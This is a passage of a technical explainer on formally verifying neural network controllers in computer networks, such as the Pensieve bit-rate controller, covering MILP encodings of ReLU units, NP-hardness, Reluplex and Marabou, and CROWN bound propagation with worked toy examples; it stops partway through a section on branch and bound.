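# Formal verification of neural network controllers in networked systems against perturbed inputs

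## Learned network controllers and what it means to verify a decision

A neural network controller is a trained neural network that maps measurements of a system to an action. In computer networks, such controllers choose the bit rate of a video stream, the rate at which a sender transmits packets, the objects that a cache keeps and the radio capacity that each service receives. Formal verification proves mathematically, usually with software, that a system meets a stated requirement in every case the requirement covers. For a network controller, the requirement is often stability, meaning that no small change in the measurements would have made the controller act differently. Operators care about this because measurements contain noise and an attacker may be able to alter them.

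A controller works in a loop. At each step it receives a description of the system (the state) and selects an action, and the system moves to a new state. *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification* (Dethise, Canini and Narodytska, INFOCOM 2021) stresses that the new state depends both on the action and on factors the controller does not control. For example, a video player that requests a larger file will wait longer for it, but how much longer depends on who else is using the link.

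Most of these controllers are trained with deep reinforcement learning (DRL). The network tries actions and receives a number (the reward) after each one, and training adjusts its parameters to raise the expected sum of future rewards, with distant rewards counting for less. Nobody supplies the correct actions during training. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* that verification therefore has no list of correct actions to check the controller against, so an engineer has to define acceptable behaviour. The parameters stay fixed after training, and verification examines the resulting function from inputs to outputs, whatever algorithm produced it.

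### Pensieve, a learned bit-rate controller

Four successive verification studies, from 2019 to 2026, have examined the same controller. Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017), in *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*, built it to choose bit rates for video. A streaming server stores each video as chunks of about four seconds and keeps every chunk at several bit rates. The player downloads chunks one at a time into a buffer and plays from the buffer. A higher bit rate gives a better picture but takes longer to arrive, and if the buffer runs dry, playback stalls (engineers call this rebuffering). Before each download, something has to choose the bit rate. Earlier algorithms did so by fixed rules, or by planning a few chunks ahead with a forecast of throughput. Pensieve learns the choice from 25 numbers in six groups:

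| Input group | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Throughput during each of the last eight chunk downloads | 8 |
| Download time of each of the last eight chunks | 8 |
| Size of the next chunk at each available bit rate | 6 |
| Video currently in the buffer | 1 |
| Chunks left in the video | 1 |
| Bit rate of the last chunk | 1 |

Its six possible actions are bitrates of 300, 750, 1200, 1850, 2850 and 4300 kbps, which correspond to video resolutions from 240p to 1440p. In the version that Dethise and colleagues verified, each input group feeds its own block of 128 units, all six blocks feed a shared second layer of 128 units, and that layer feeds the six outputs. The network has about 110,000 parameters, of which 6 × 128 × 128 = 98,304 are weights between the two hidden layers.

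The reward is a standard measure of viewing quality. For a video of N chunks, where chunk n has bit rate Rₙ and causes Tₙ seconds of stalled playback, it is

QoE = Σ q(Rₙ) − μ Σ Tₙ − Σ |q(Rₙ₊₁) − q(Rₙ)|

The first term rewards picture quality, the second penalizes stalls, and the third penalizes jumps in quality between neighbouring chunks. Mao and colleagues trained versions with three choices of q. In the simplest, q(R) is the bit rate in Mbps and μ is 4.3, so one second of stalling cancels the quality reward for a chunk at the top bit rate. A switch from 1850 to 4300 kbps incurs a single penalty of 2.45.

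Training Pensieve took about four hours in a simulator that replays recorded throughput from American broadband lines and Norwegian mobile networks and can run through 100 hours of video in ten minutes. In tests, Pensieve improved average viewing quality by 12 to 25 per cent over the best existing scheme. This is a strong average result, but it does not show what the controller does on any particular input that the traces did not contain.

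### Scores, margins and linear pieces

Pensieve's hidden units use the activation function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Each unit computes a weighted sum of the values from the previous layer, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive or zero otherwise. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* with a toy network that has two inputs, u and v, two hidden layers of two units each, and one output. The first layer computes ReLU(u + 2v + 1) and ReLU(−5u + v + 2). At u = v = 1, the first layer outputs 4 and 0, the second outputs 0 and 9, and the network outputs −18.

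Two of the four hidden units output zero at this point and at all nearby inputs. The other two pass their sums on unchanged, so near (1, 1) the network reduces to one linear formula, −6u − 12v. Further away, different units are active and a different formula applies. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, with one piece for each feasible on-off pattern of its units, and n units allow at most 2ⁿ patterns. This structure makes exact proofs possible, but the number of pieces means they take a lot of computation.

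The last layer of Pensieve computes six scores, one per bit rate, and a softmax function turns them into probabilities. During training, the controller explores by sampling its action from these probabilities. Zangooei and colleagues observe that operators commonly drop this randomness in deployment and take the action with the highest probability. Because softmax preserves order, that action also has the highest score, so a verifier can ignore the softmax and compare scores directly.

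Proofs that rely on the highest-score rule assume that the controller always picks the action with the highest score. Dethise and colleagues proved that the 1200 kbps bit rate never has the highest score across a range of conditions that ought to favour it. However, a Pensieve that still draws its actions at random will occasionally pick 1200 kbps under those conditions.

Under the highest-score rule, one number captures how a decision stands. Let a be the action the controller selects at some measured input p. The margin at any other input x is

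m(x) = (score of a at x) − (highest score of any other action at x)

The margin at p cannot be negative. If noise or an attacker replaces p with x, the decision changes exactly when m(x) is below zero, since ties go to a. A large margin at p is reassuring but does not guarantee that the decision will hold, because scores can change steeply. In the toy network, raising v by 0.1 near (1, 1) moves the output by 1.2. Whether the decision can change therefore depends on the lowest margin over the set of inputs that could replace p.

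### Queries, certificates and counterexamples

A verification query makes this precise. It has a precondition on the inputs, the network itself, and a postcondition that the outputs should satisfy. The property holds if every input that meets the precondition produces an output that meets the postcondition. A verifier attacks the statement from the other side and searches for an input x with

pre(x) and y = NN(x) and not post(y)

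where NN is the function the network computes. If no such x exists, the property holds, and the proof of this is a certificate. If one exists, the verifier returns it as a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it once.

For the toy network, suppose the property is that the output is always positive. The precondition allows all inputs, and the negated postcondition is that the output is zero or less. The input (1, 1) gives an output of −18, which refutes the property. For a Pensieve decision, the precondition might let each input i differ from its measured value by at most ε·kᵢ, where kᵢ is a scale for that input and ε is called the attack power. The postcondition is that the chosen bit rate keeps the highest score, and its negation is a negative margin. A certificate then means that no change within these limits, to any combination of the 25 inputs, alters the decision.

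A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every query with either a certificate or a counterexample. Some tools trade completeness for speed. They compute safe but loose limits on the network's outputs and succeed only if those limits rule out a violation, so a property may still be true when the tool fails to prove it. Complete tools can need far more computing time because the verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. In practice, they are also stopped at a deadline. Zangooei and colleagues allow 600 seconds per query and record each outcome as safe, unsafe or unknown. Unknown results deserve attention in any verification study because they leave open whether the property holds, even when the method is complete.

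A certificate covers all of the infinitely many inputs in its set, while a test covers only one. Trying just ten values for each of Pensieve's 25 inputs would take 10²⁵ runs, or some 300 billion years at a million runs per second, and would still leave gaps between the grid points. Adversarial attacks search far more efficiently. The best-known simple attack computes the direction in which each input most increases the network's error and moves every input by ε in that direction. If an attack succeeds, no proof is needed. If it fails, either no harmful input exists or the search missed it, and the attack cannot show which. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, accordingly treat searching for adversarial inputs and proving that a neighbourhood contains none as separate problems.

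Eliyahu and colleagues add a reason specific to networking. The usual statistical guarantees for machine learning assume that conditions in use match those in training. Network controllers train in simulators or on recorded traces, then run on links where routes change and new traffic appears, so good results on held-out traces are weak evidence of how they will perform there. A certificate covers every input in the set, however unlikely.

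Certificates are limited by the choice of property. A controller that selects 300 kbps whatever it measures is stable and would pass every robustness query. Proofs of stability are useful for a controller that already performs well.

### Why network controllers suit verification

Large vision models are hard to verify exactly because they have millions of parameters and take raw pixels as input. Controllers for networks are much smaller. Eliyahu and colleagues list the neuron counts of thirteen learned systems, including 20 for DeepRM, which schedules jobs in a computing cluster, 48 for Aurora, which controls sending rates, 384 for Pensieve, 1,200 for the traffic optimiser AuTO, and about 1,500 for the largest, a database optimiser. (Conventions for counting differ; the layout Dethise and colleagues describe gives Pensieve 896 hidden units.) At that time, the best verifiers could handle tens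 of thousands of neurons at most.

Eliyahu and colleagues attribute this to human experts, who feed the controller throughput, delay or buffer level so that the network does not have to extract them from raw data. Pensieve's design experiments are consistent with this explanation. When Mao and colleagues varied the width of its layers, 64 units did as well as 128 (average quality 5.496 against 5.489). Five hidden layers did worse than one (4.253 against 5.489), though they kept the training settings fixed, which may have handicapped the deeper networks. Doubling the history from eight chunks to sixteen improved quality by only 1 per cent. The controllers also have few actions, with 6 in Pensieve and 30 in CMARS, a controller for wireless resources. Zangooei and colleagues attribute the small number to the amount of training data that large action sets require.

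Meaningful inputs also make properties easier to write. The rule "if the buffer is nearly empty and recent downloads were slow, choose a low bit rate" translates directly into bounds on a few of Pensieve's 25 numbers, while a similar rule about individual pixels would be of little use.

Piecewise-linear verifiers are an imperfect fit for these controllers. They cannot exactly represent the smooth activation functions that some controllers use. Pensieve's inputs also depend on one another, because throughput multiplied by download time must equal the chunk size. This constraint is not linear because it multiplies two variables, so a verifier that treats the throughput and download-time histories as independent will consider inputs that no real download could produce.

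### From the first study to ranges of inputs

In *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*, Kazak, Barrett and colleagues (2019) present what they describe as the first application of formal verification to deep reinforcement learning. Their tool, Verily, passes queries to Marabou, a complete verifier for piecewise-linear networks. They checked two properties of Pensieve in situations where the right action is obvious. When one chunk is left, the buffer is well filled and past chunks downloaded quickly at the highest bit rate, the controller should choose the highest bit rate again. When the buffer holds less than four seconds of video and past chunks downloaded slowly at the lowest bit rate, it should choose the lowest.

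To keep the inputs realistic, they ran 160 queries per property, each of which fixed one history of download times and limited throughput to values plausible for that history. Each query took about 40 seconds. Both properties failed, and in 55 of the counterexamples to the first, Pensieve chose the lowest bit rate. One counterexample is enough to refute a property, but if all 160 queries had found none, the property would still have been unverified for every other download history.

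The results for two other controllers were mixed. DeepRM satisfied only one of four properties, which was that it always schedules a single large job when the cluster is idle. Some of its inputs encode resource use in a form meant only for visual display, and Kazak and colleagues found that changing these inputs alone could trigger bad decisions. For Custard, a congestion controller, they proved that a lone sender on a clean link cannot remain stuck at its current rate in any steady state of the specified kind. They proved this for a retrained copy because the original used smooth activation functions. They also caution that deployed systems may contain hand-written checks that override the network, and that all such results depend on the training data and how long the network was trained.

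In 2021, Dethise and colleagues measured how large an input change a given decision can withstand by computing the smallest attack power that alters it. The same year, Eliyahu and colleagues, including three of the 2019 study's four authors, observed that the study's queries had in effect concerned single decisions. They built a tool, whiRL, to verify sequences in which each decision shapes the next input. The 2021 robustness checks still tested point properties, which are requirements that start from one concrete input chosen by a person. Zangooei and colleagues moved to symbolic properties with diffRL in 2026. These properties compare the controller's decisions at related inputs across a range of states.

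## Encoding a neural network exactly as constraints

To let a solver answer a verification query, Dethise and colleagues translate the neural network, the permitted inputs and the negated property into one mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Any solution contains a counterexample to the property, and a proof that no solution exists certifies that the property holds for all permitted inputs.

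The following toy controller is small enough to work through by hand. Its inputs are recent throughput x₁ and buffer level x₂, both scaled to run from 0 to 1, and it chooses between a high and a low bit rate. It has two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The high bit rate scores h₁ and the low one scores h₂ + 0.2, so the margin of the high bit rate is m = h₁ − h₂ − 0.2. The controller picks the high bit rate when m is positive. At a throughput of 0.6 and a buffer level of 0.5, h₁ is 0.7, h₂ is 0.1 and m is 0.4, so the controller picks the high bit rate. Suppose an attacker has power ε = 0.12. Both inputs have a scale kᵢ of 1, so the attacker can report any throughput from 0.48 to 0.72 and any buffer level from 0.38 to 0.62. The query is whether any such pair changes the decision.

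### One ReLU as linear constraints

The weighted sum inside a hidden unit is already linear, so only the ReLU needs special treatment. Dethise and colleagues use an encoding from Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, which gives each unit two variables, y and s:

y − s = w·x + b, with y ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0

Here y is the unit's output and s is how far the sum falls below zero. A sum of 3 gives y = 3 and s = 0, and a sum of −3 gives y = 0 and s = 3.

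These conditions alone are too loose. A sum of 3 also fits y = 10 and s = 7, since adding the same amount to both variables leaves their difference unchanged. Fischetti and Jo warn against fixing this by asking the solver to minimize y + s, because the solver would then favour inputs that bring the sums close to zero, and the model would no longer represent the network. Instead, a binary variable z, which can only be 0 or 1, forces one of the two to zero:

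z = 1 ⇒ s = 0

z = 0 ⇒ y = 0

The INFOCOM paper by Dethise and colleagues prints the equation with the wrong sign on s, as y = w·x + b − s. Since y and s must be non-negative, this equation has no solution when the sum w·x + b is −3, and it permits an output of 0 when the sum is 3. Fischetti and Jo's equation has the correct sign. The error is probably only in the paper's text, since a solver using the printed equation would reject any input that gives some unit a negative sum.

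Many solvers accept the two implications directly and convert them into inequalities:

y ≤ M⁺z and s ≤ M⁻(1 − z)

The constants must be large enough that the weighted sum always lies between −M⁻ and M⁺. Otherwise the constraints exclude some of the real network's behavior, and a certificate may be false. Constants larger than necessary still give a correct answer, but it takes longer to find because solvers typically begin by letting z take fractional values. With M⁺ = 1000, a z of only 0.001 permits an output of 1, so this first pass rules out very little. Sälzer and Lange (2022) note in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that suitable constants are only guaranteed to exist when every input is bounded above and below.

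Fischetti and Jo measured how the constants affect solving time by searching for changes that make small digit-recognition networks misread an image, with a five-minute limit per search. On a network with 54 hidden units, the solver finished 24 per cent of searches with its default constants and 98 per cent with tighter ones that Fischetti and Jo had computed beforehand. Average time fell from 263 to 44 seconds.

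Once the inputs are fixed, the constraints determine every other value in the network, except z when a sum is exactly zero, where either choice gives the same output. The encoded network on its own therefore has a solution for every permitted input, and only the negated property can make the constraints contradictory. Convolutional layers, which Pensieve uses for its throughput and download-time histories, are encoded the same way, with each sum taken over the few inputs that the filter covers.

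### Scores, discrete inputs and physical limits

The softmax at the end of Pensieve is not piecewise linear, so this encoding cannot represent it. It gives action i the probability

exp(score i) / Σⱼ exp(score j)

Softmax preserves the order of the scores because the exponential function is increasing and all actions share the same denominator. A query about which action comes first can therefore leave softmax out. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

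Queries about the probabilities themselves may be nonlinear. With two actions, the condition that the first has a probability above 0.9 is still linear, because it holds exactly when the first score exceeds the second by more than ln 9, or about 2.2. With six actions, the same condition depends on a sum of five exponentials and cannot be expressed exactly in a linear program. An operator who runs Pensieve with random sampling and wants to prove that it rarely picks a risky bit rate needs a different encoding or an approximation.

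Dethise and colleagues encode the condition that action a has the highest score by adding a binary variable pⱼ for each action j. Each pⱼ equals 1 exactly when a scores at least as high as j, and the condition requires every pⱼ to equal 1. An attack query negates this condition by requiring at least one pⱼ to be 0, and the solver can choose which action j scores higher than a.

The solver can also minimize the margin. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, do this for networks that classify the state of a power grid as safe or unsafe. If the smallest difference between the two scores within distance ε of the input is above zero, no permitted change alters the classification. A controller with more actions needs one minimization per rival action, so Pensieve needs five. The minimum also shows how close the decision came to changing. Dethise and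 colleagues award a tie to the action under examination, while Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis count it as unsafe, which is more cautious because a wrong "safe" classification could cause a blackout.

The inputs also need constraints. The network accepts any real number as the previous bit rate, but a player can only have used one of six. Without a constraint, the solver might return a counterexample with a previous bit rate of 1500 kbps, which Pensieve does not offer. Dethise and colleagues add one binary variable per allowed value and require exactly one of them to equal 1. Simpler constraints keep throughput from being negative and the buffer from exceeding its capacity. These physical limits also shrink the solver's search space.

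Dethise and colleagues' tool can also infer such limits from a training dataset. It treats an input with few distinct values as discrete and otherwise takes the lowest and highest recorded values as its range. This saves work, but the proof then covers only the values or ranges found in the dataset. If no trace contains a link faster than 6 Mbps, the proof doesn't cover faster links, which a real player may well encounter. Limits that follow from the physics or from the player's code are safer. The inference also misses constraints that involve several inputs, so an engineer has to add those by hand.

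### The toy query, written out

Over the full range of inputs, the first unit's sum lies between −1 and 2 and the second's between −1 and 1, which supplies the constants. The query at ε = 0.12 is then:

| Part of the query | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Permitted inputs | 0.48 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.72 and 0.38 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.62 |
| First hidden unit | h₁ − s₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ − 1, with h₁ ≤ 2z₁ and s₁ ≤ 1 − z₁ |
| Second hidden unit | h₂ − s₂ = x₁ − x₂, with h₂ ≤ z₂ and s₂ ≤ 1 − z₂ |
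| Types of variable | h₁, h₂, s₁, s₂ ≥ 0, and z₁, z₂ are 0 or 1 |
| Decision changes | h₁ − h₂ − 0.2 ≤ 0 |

The last row uses "≤" because linear programs cannot express a strict inequality. A tie therefore counts as a change, so a certificate proves slightly more than the query requires.

With z₁ and z₂ set, only an ordinary linear program remains, which solvers handle quickly. Two binary variables give four cases:

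| First unit | Second unit | Margin | Lowest value for permitted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x₁ + 2x₂ − 1.2 | 0.04, at (0.48, 0.38) |
| on | off | 2x₁ + x₂ − 1.2 | 0.24, at (0.48, 0.48) |
| off | on | x₂ − x₁ − 0.2 | no such input |
| off | off | −0.2 | no such input |

The last two cases are empty because the first unit's sum never drops below 0.34 for these inputs. In the other two cases the margin stays positive, so no input satisfies all the constraints and the decision cannot change at ε = 0.12. The worst input understates both the throughput and the buffer level, which reduces the margin from 0.4 to just 0.04.

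### Why the cost can grow exponentially

With n undetermined ReLUs, a solver may have to check 2ⁿ cases. If all 896 of Pensieve's hidden units are undetermined, that is a 270-digit number. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) first proved that the verification problem is NP-complete.

Their argument turns a well-known logic problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses, each of which lists three true-or-false conditions and needs at least one to be true. The problem is to decide whether some assignment satisfies every clause, and no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Katz and colleagues represent false as 0 and true as 1 and compute for each clause

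1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

For each clause of a 3-SAT formula, the network computes 1 if any of the clause's three conditions is true and 0 if none is. It then adds these values, so its output can equal the number of clauses exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast verifier for every ReLU network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem fast.

Sälzer and Lange found and repaired two gaps in this proof. First, the inputs are real numbers, so they could take values such as 0.5. Katz and colleagues add units to exclude such values, but for an input of 0.5 those units output 0, which the stated limits allow. Second, the proof claims that a proposed solution can be checked quickly, but it doesn't limit how many digits the solution might need. Sälzer and Lange instead use an on-off pattern as the proposed solution, because each pattern leaves a linear program that takes polynomial time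 to solve.

The repaired result is stronger than the original because it shows that the problem remains NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. Pensieve's shallow design therefore does not avoid the worst-case hardness. But if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, regardless of the number of inputs.

In practice, solving time depends on how many ReLUs a query leaves undetermined. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes how MIPVerify, a verifier built on MILP, first looks for units whose sums cannot change sign within the permitted inputs and replaces each one it finds with either a constant zero or a linear formula, which removes its binary variable. Solving time is then exponential only in the number of undetermined units, according to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*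 (2025). In the toy query, the first unit is always on, so one binary variable remains and there are only two cases to check.

This probably helps explain why Dethise and colleagues could settle most of their Pensieve queries within 20 seconds, while Fischetti and Jo had difficulty with a network of 54 units. The digit searches put no limit on how much a pixel could change, while many of the Pensieve queries held most inputs fixed or allowed only small changes. Pensieve queries also take longer when the inputs can vary more. Dethise and colleagues proved in about seven seconds that one decision would stay the same whatever the four most recent download times were. When they let all eight download times vary, the solver found neither a counterexample nor a proof within an hour.

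### How SMT solvers search the same cases

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine a search over logical choices with a procedure for arithmetic. An SMT solver could split every ReLU into its two cases at the start, but this is practical only for very small networks. Reluplex postpones the splits. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, which starts from values that violate some bounds and repairs them one at a time. Reluplex stores each ReLU as a pair of variables, one for the weighted sum and one for the output, and temporarily allows the output to differ from the ReLU of the weighted sum.

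Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network of two hidden units whose output always equals its input. The query is whether the output can be at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every variable at zero and raises the output to 0.5. The equations then require the first unit to output 0.5, but its weighted sum is still zero. Reluplex fixes the mismatch by raising the sum to 0.5, which moves the input to 0.5. The second unit's sum becomes −0.5 and its output is already zero, so all the constraints hold and Reluplex has found a solution without splitting either unit.

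If a ReLU unit's input and output variables keep violating the ReLU constraint after repairs, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit active and one with it inactive. Katz and colleagues set the limit at five repairs per unit. After a split, the solver tightens the bounds on other variables, which often determines whether further units are active or inactive. When it reaches a contradiction, it identifies which split caused it. If the fifth of eight nested splits is responsible, the solver can undo the sixth, seventh and eighth at once.

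Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, and splitting about a tenth of them often settled the rest. To prove that 42 of the networks never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, Reluplex needed about 52,000 splits in total, compared with a theoretical maximum of 2³⁰⁰ for each network. Harder properties took far longer. One needed 1.5 million splits and four and a half days of computing across 41 networks, and Reluplex timed out on four others. Larger perturbation sets also took longer to verify. Around one input, a robustness proof took 6 seconds at a distance of 0.01 and just over four hours at 0.1.

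Reluplex solved each of eight simple queries within 93 seconds, while the commercial MILP solver Gurobi solved three and timed out after four hours on the others. This is weak evidence against MILP in general. All eight queries had solutions, so none tested whether a solver could prove that a violation is impossible. Katz and colleagues also gave Gurobi a very large constant M for every unit, and Fischetti and Jo's results show how much tighter constants can help a solver.

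The two approaches have since grown closer. Marabou, the verifier used in the first study of Pensieve, began as a new implementation of Reluplex. Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024) report in *Marabou 2.0* that its default procedure is now different. It adds up how far the current values violate the ReLU constraints, tries to reduce that total, and splits on the unit that affects it most. Marabou can also pass the whole problem to Gurobi, because each method works well on some queries that the other handles poorly.

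Wu and colleagues also describe an option that records a proof whenever Marabou finds no violation. The proof is a tree with one branch for each side of a split, and each branch ends in a combination of equations that contradicts the variables' limits. The toy query has a proof of this kind:

- With the first unit off, 2x₁ + x₂ would have to be at most 1, but the lowest permitted inputs already give 2 × 0.48 + 0.38 = 1.34.
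- With both units on, a changed decision needs x₁ + 2x₂ to be at most 1.2, but the lowest permitted inputs give 0.48 + 2 × 0.38 = 1.24.
- With only the first unit on, a changed decision needs 2x₁ + x₂ to be at most 1.2, and again the lowest possible value is 1.34.

A separate program can check these sums without repeating the solver's search, so it can catch errors in that search. However, Marabou can record proofs only with some of its features, which do not yet include parallel solving.

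### RL-Cache and the limits of exactness

The encoding is exact, apart from rounding in the solver's arithmetic, as long as the network consists of linear sums and ReLUs. Dethise and colleagues also tried RL-Cache, a controller that does not meet this condition. RL-Cache decides which objects to store in a content delivery network, a set of servers that keep copies of popular files near users. It uses the exponential linear unit (ELU), which returns z when z is positive and α(exp(z) − 1) otherwise, where α is a positive constant. The negative side is a curve, so no finite set of linear pieces can reproduce it exactly.

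Dethise and colleagues replaced ELU with a shifted ReLU, which for α = 1 is usually max(−1, z). This equals ReLU(z + 1) − 1, so the ReLU encoding still applies. The two functions agree for positive z and differ most at z = −1, where ELU gives −0.63 and the shifted ReLU gives −1. Later layers can magnify or cancel such differences. The researchers observed that the substitution generally made a negligible difference in the trained network and did not change its output, but acknowledged that it weakens the guarantee.

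The approximation weakens certificates more than counterexamples. Anyone can run a counterexample through the real RL-Cache to see whether it still violates the property. A certificate for the substitute network can't be checked this way, because the real network might violate the property at an input where the substitute does not. Dethise and colleagues suggest approximating the curve with more straight pieces, which reduces the error but adds binary variables and slows the solver.

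Another remedy keeps certificates valid by letting the constraints allow any output in a band that contains ELU. For α = 1, ELU lies between the shifted ReLU and the shifted ReLU plus 0.37, so constraints that allow this whole band cover everything the real network can do. The solver may then report violations that cannot occur in the real network, so the method is sound but no longer complete. Marabou takes a similar approach to two other smooth functions, the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, and refines its approximation where a reported violation turns out to be false.

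A second problem is that RL-Cache transforms its inputs before they reach the network. Operators think in terms of an object's size and how recently and how often users requested it, so a range written for one of these quantities has to be converted into a range for the transformed one. Dethise and colleagues require the transformation to turn each convex region into a finite number of convex regions, which they then verify separately. A region is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

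When the code transforms each input on its own, ranges and lists of values can be converted exactly. For example, a base-10 logarithm turns sizes from 1 to 100 KB into values from 0 to 2, and every value in between corresponds to a real size. Conditions that combine inputs may not convert exactly. If the code takes the logarithm of each of two sizes, the condition that the sizes add up to at most 100 KB becomes a convex region with a curved edge, which a linear program can only approximate.

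Dethise and colleagues tested only generic properties on RL-Cache, such as which on-off patterns can lead to a given output. Their results show that a solver can process the network, but not whether the network makes sensible caching decisions, such as preferring a small, recently requested object to a large, stale one.

A neural network with an unusual architecture can sometimes be encoded without approximation. Decima, a job scheduler for computing clusters, uses a graph neural network, which standard model files represent poorly. According to Wu and colleagues, researchers wrote its constraints by hand and verified the original design with Marabou. They checked whether users could get a job scheduled earlier by misstating the resources it needs. Marabou proved that users could not do this for the vast majority of the job profiles examined, but found a way to do so for some.

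## Bounding outputs and splitting cases to reach larger networks

Bound propagation computes a lower bound on the margin instead of searching case by case, as exact solvers do. If the bound is above zero, the decision cannot change. Otherwise, the verifier has to tighten the bound or split the query into smaller cases.

The toy controller from the previous section illustrates each step. At its measured input, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.5, the margin m = h₁ − h₂ − 0.2 is 0.4, and the exact calculation gave a lowest margin of 0.04 at ε = 0.12. The weighted sums for h₁ and h₂ are t₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ − 1 and t₂ = x₁ − x₂.

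### Interval bounds

The simplest method tracks a lowest and a highest value for every quantity in the network. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, give a one-line example: if x and y both lie between −1 and 1, then x + y lies between −2 and 2. More generally, when each input i can move by ε·kᵢ from its measured value pᵢ, a weighted sum stays within

w·p + b ± ε Σ |wᵢ|kᵢ

If a sum lies between l and u, its ReLU lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u). The verifier uses these ranges as the inputs to the next layer and continues to the output. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

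In the toy controller, both scales kᵢ are 1:

| Quantity | Range | Range at ε = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| t₁ | 0.7 ± 3ε | 0.34 to 1.06 |
| t₂ | 0.1 ± 2ε | −0.14 to 0.34 |

The margin is lowest when h₁ is as low as possible and h₂ as high as possible:

m ≥ (0.7 − 3ε) − (0.1 + 2ε) − 0.2 = 0.4 − 5ε

This certifies the decision for any ε below 0.08. At ε = 0.12 the bound is −0.2, far below the true minimum of 0.04. The bound is loose because it combines values that cannot occur together: h₁ reaches 0.34 only when throughput is 0.48, and h₂ reaches 0.34 only when throughput is 0.72. Interval bounds do not account for both units reading the same input, and in deeper networks such errors build up from layer to layer.

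### Replacing an undetermined ReLU with straight lines

CROWN, a method that Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced, keeps the connection to the inputs. It bounds each unit by linear formulas instead of fixed numbers. The verifier first needs limits l and u on the unit's weighted sum t. If t cannot change sign, the unit is already linear. Otherwise it is undetermined, and two lines enclose its output h:

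αt ≤ h ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l), where 0 ≤ α ≤ 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, from 0 at t = l to u at t = u. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope α from 0 to 1 is valid.

CROWN starts at the margin and works backwards. Where a unit raises the margin, CROWN substitutes the lower line, and where it reduces the margin, the upper line. It then replaces each weighted sum with its formula in terms of the previous layer, and repeats this until only the inputs remain. The result is a single linear formula, a·x + c, that never exceeds the margin. Its lowest value over the perturbation set is

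a·p + c − ε Σ |aᵢ|kᵢ

In the toy controller, both units are always on while ε is at most 0.05. The margin is then exactly x₁ + 2x₂ − 1.2, and its lowest value is 0.4 − 3ε. Above 0.05, h₂ becomes undetermined, with l = 0.1 − 2ε and u = 0.1 + 2ε. Since the margin subtracts h₂, CROWN needs the upper line:

h₂ ≤ (0.1 + 2ε)(t₂ − 0.1 + 2ε)/4ε

After this substitution, the margin formula rises with both inputs, so it is lowest at x₁ = 0.6 − ε and x₂ = 0.5 − ε. At that point t₁ is 0.7 − 3ε and t₂ is 0.1, which makes the upper line equal to 0.05 + ε. The bound is therefore

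m ≥ (0.7 − 3ε) − (0.05 + ε) − 0.2 = 0.45 − 4ε

This certifies the decision for any ε below 0.1125, compared with 0.08 for intervals. It narrowly fails at ε = 0.12, where the upper line has a slope of about 0.71 and the formula is roughly 1.29x₁ + 1.71x₂ − 1.30. The formula gives 0.33 at the measured input and −0.03 at the worst one. At the worst input, the line gives h₂ as 0.17 instead of its real value of 0.1, and this error of 0.07 accounts for the whole difference between −0.03 and the true margin of 0.04.

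The improvement depends on bounding the margin, the difference between two scores, directly. Zhang and colleagues note that this gives a better result than bounding each score and subtracting. In the toy controller at ε = 0.12, separate bounds would give a score of at least 0.34 for the high bit rate and at most 0.54 for the low one. Subtracting them gives a lower bound of −0.2 on the margin, which is no better than the bound from intervals.

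When a MILP solver lets a unit's binary variable take fractional values, the unit's highest allowed output is M⁺(t + M⁻)/(M⁺ + M⁻), which equals CROWN's upper line when M⁺ = u and M⁻ = −l. With the toy query's constants of 1 for h₂, the solver's first pass would allow h₂ to be 0.55 at the worst input, and the margin would be −0.41. This helps explain why tighter constants sped up Fischetti and Jo's searches so much.

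CROWN's running time grows polynomially, in proportion to m²n³ for a network with m layers of n units each. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues computed certified bounds for a network of more than 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core. They also derived bounding lines for the sigmoid, hyperbolic tangent and arctangent, and they say a similar procedure works for ELU, the curved function in RL-Cache. A verifier could therefore bound RL-Cache's original network without replacing ELU with a shifted ReLU, as Dethise and colleagues did, but the bounds might be too loose to prove much.

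### Splitting the undetermined units

Branch and bound combines these cheap bounds with the case analysis of an exact solver. The verifier computes a bound for the whole query and stops if it is positive. If not, it picks an undetermined unit and divides the permitted inputs X into those that turn the unit on and those that turn it off. The lowest margin over X is the lower of the two parts' minima:

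min m over X = min(min m where t ≥ 0, min m where t < 0)

The unit is linear in each part, so its relaxation error disappears. The verifier bounds both parts, discards any whose bound is positive, and splits the rest again.

At ε = 0.12, the toy controller needs one split, on h₂:

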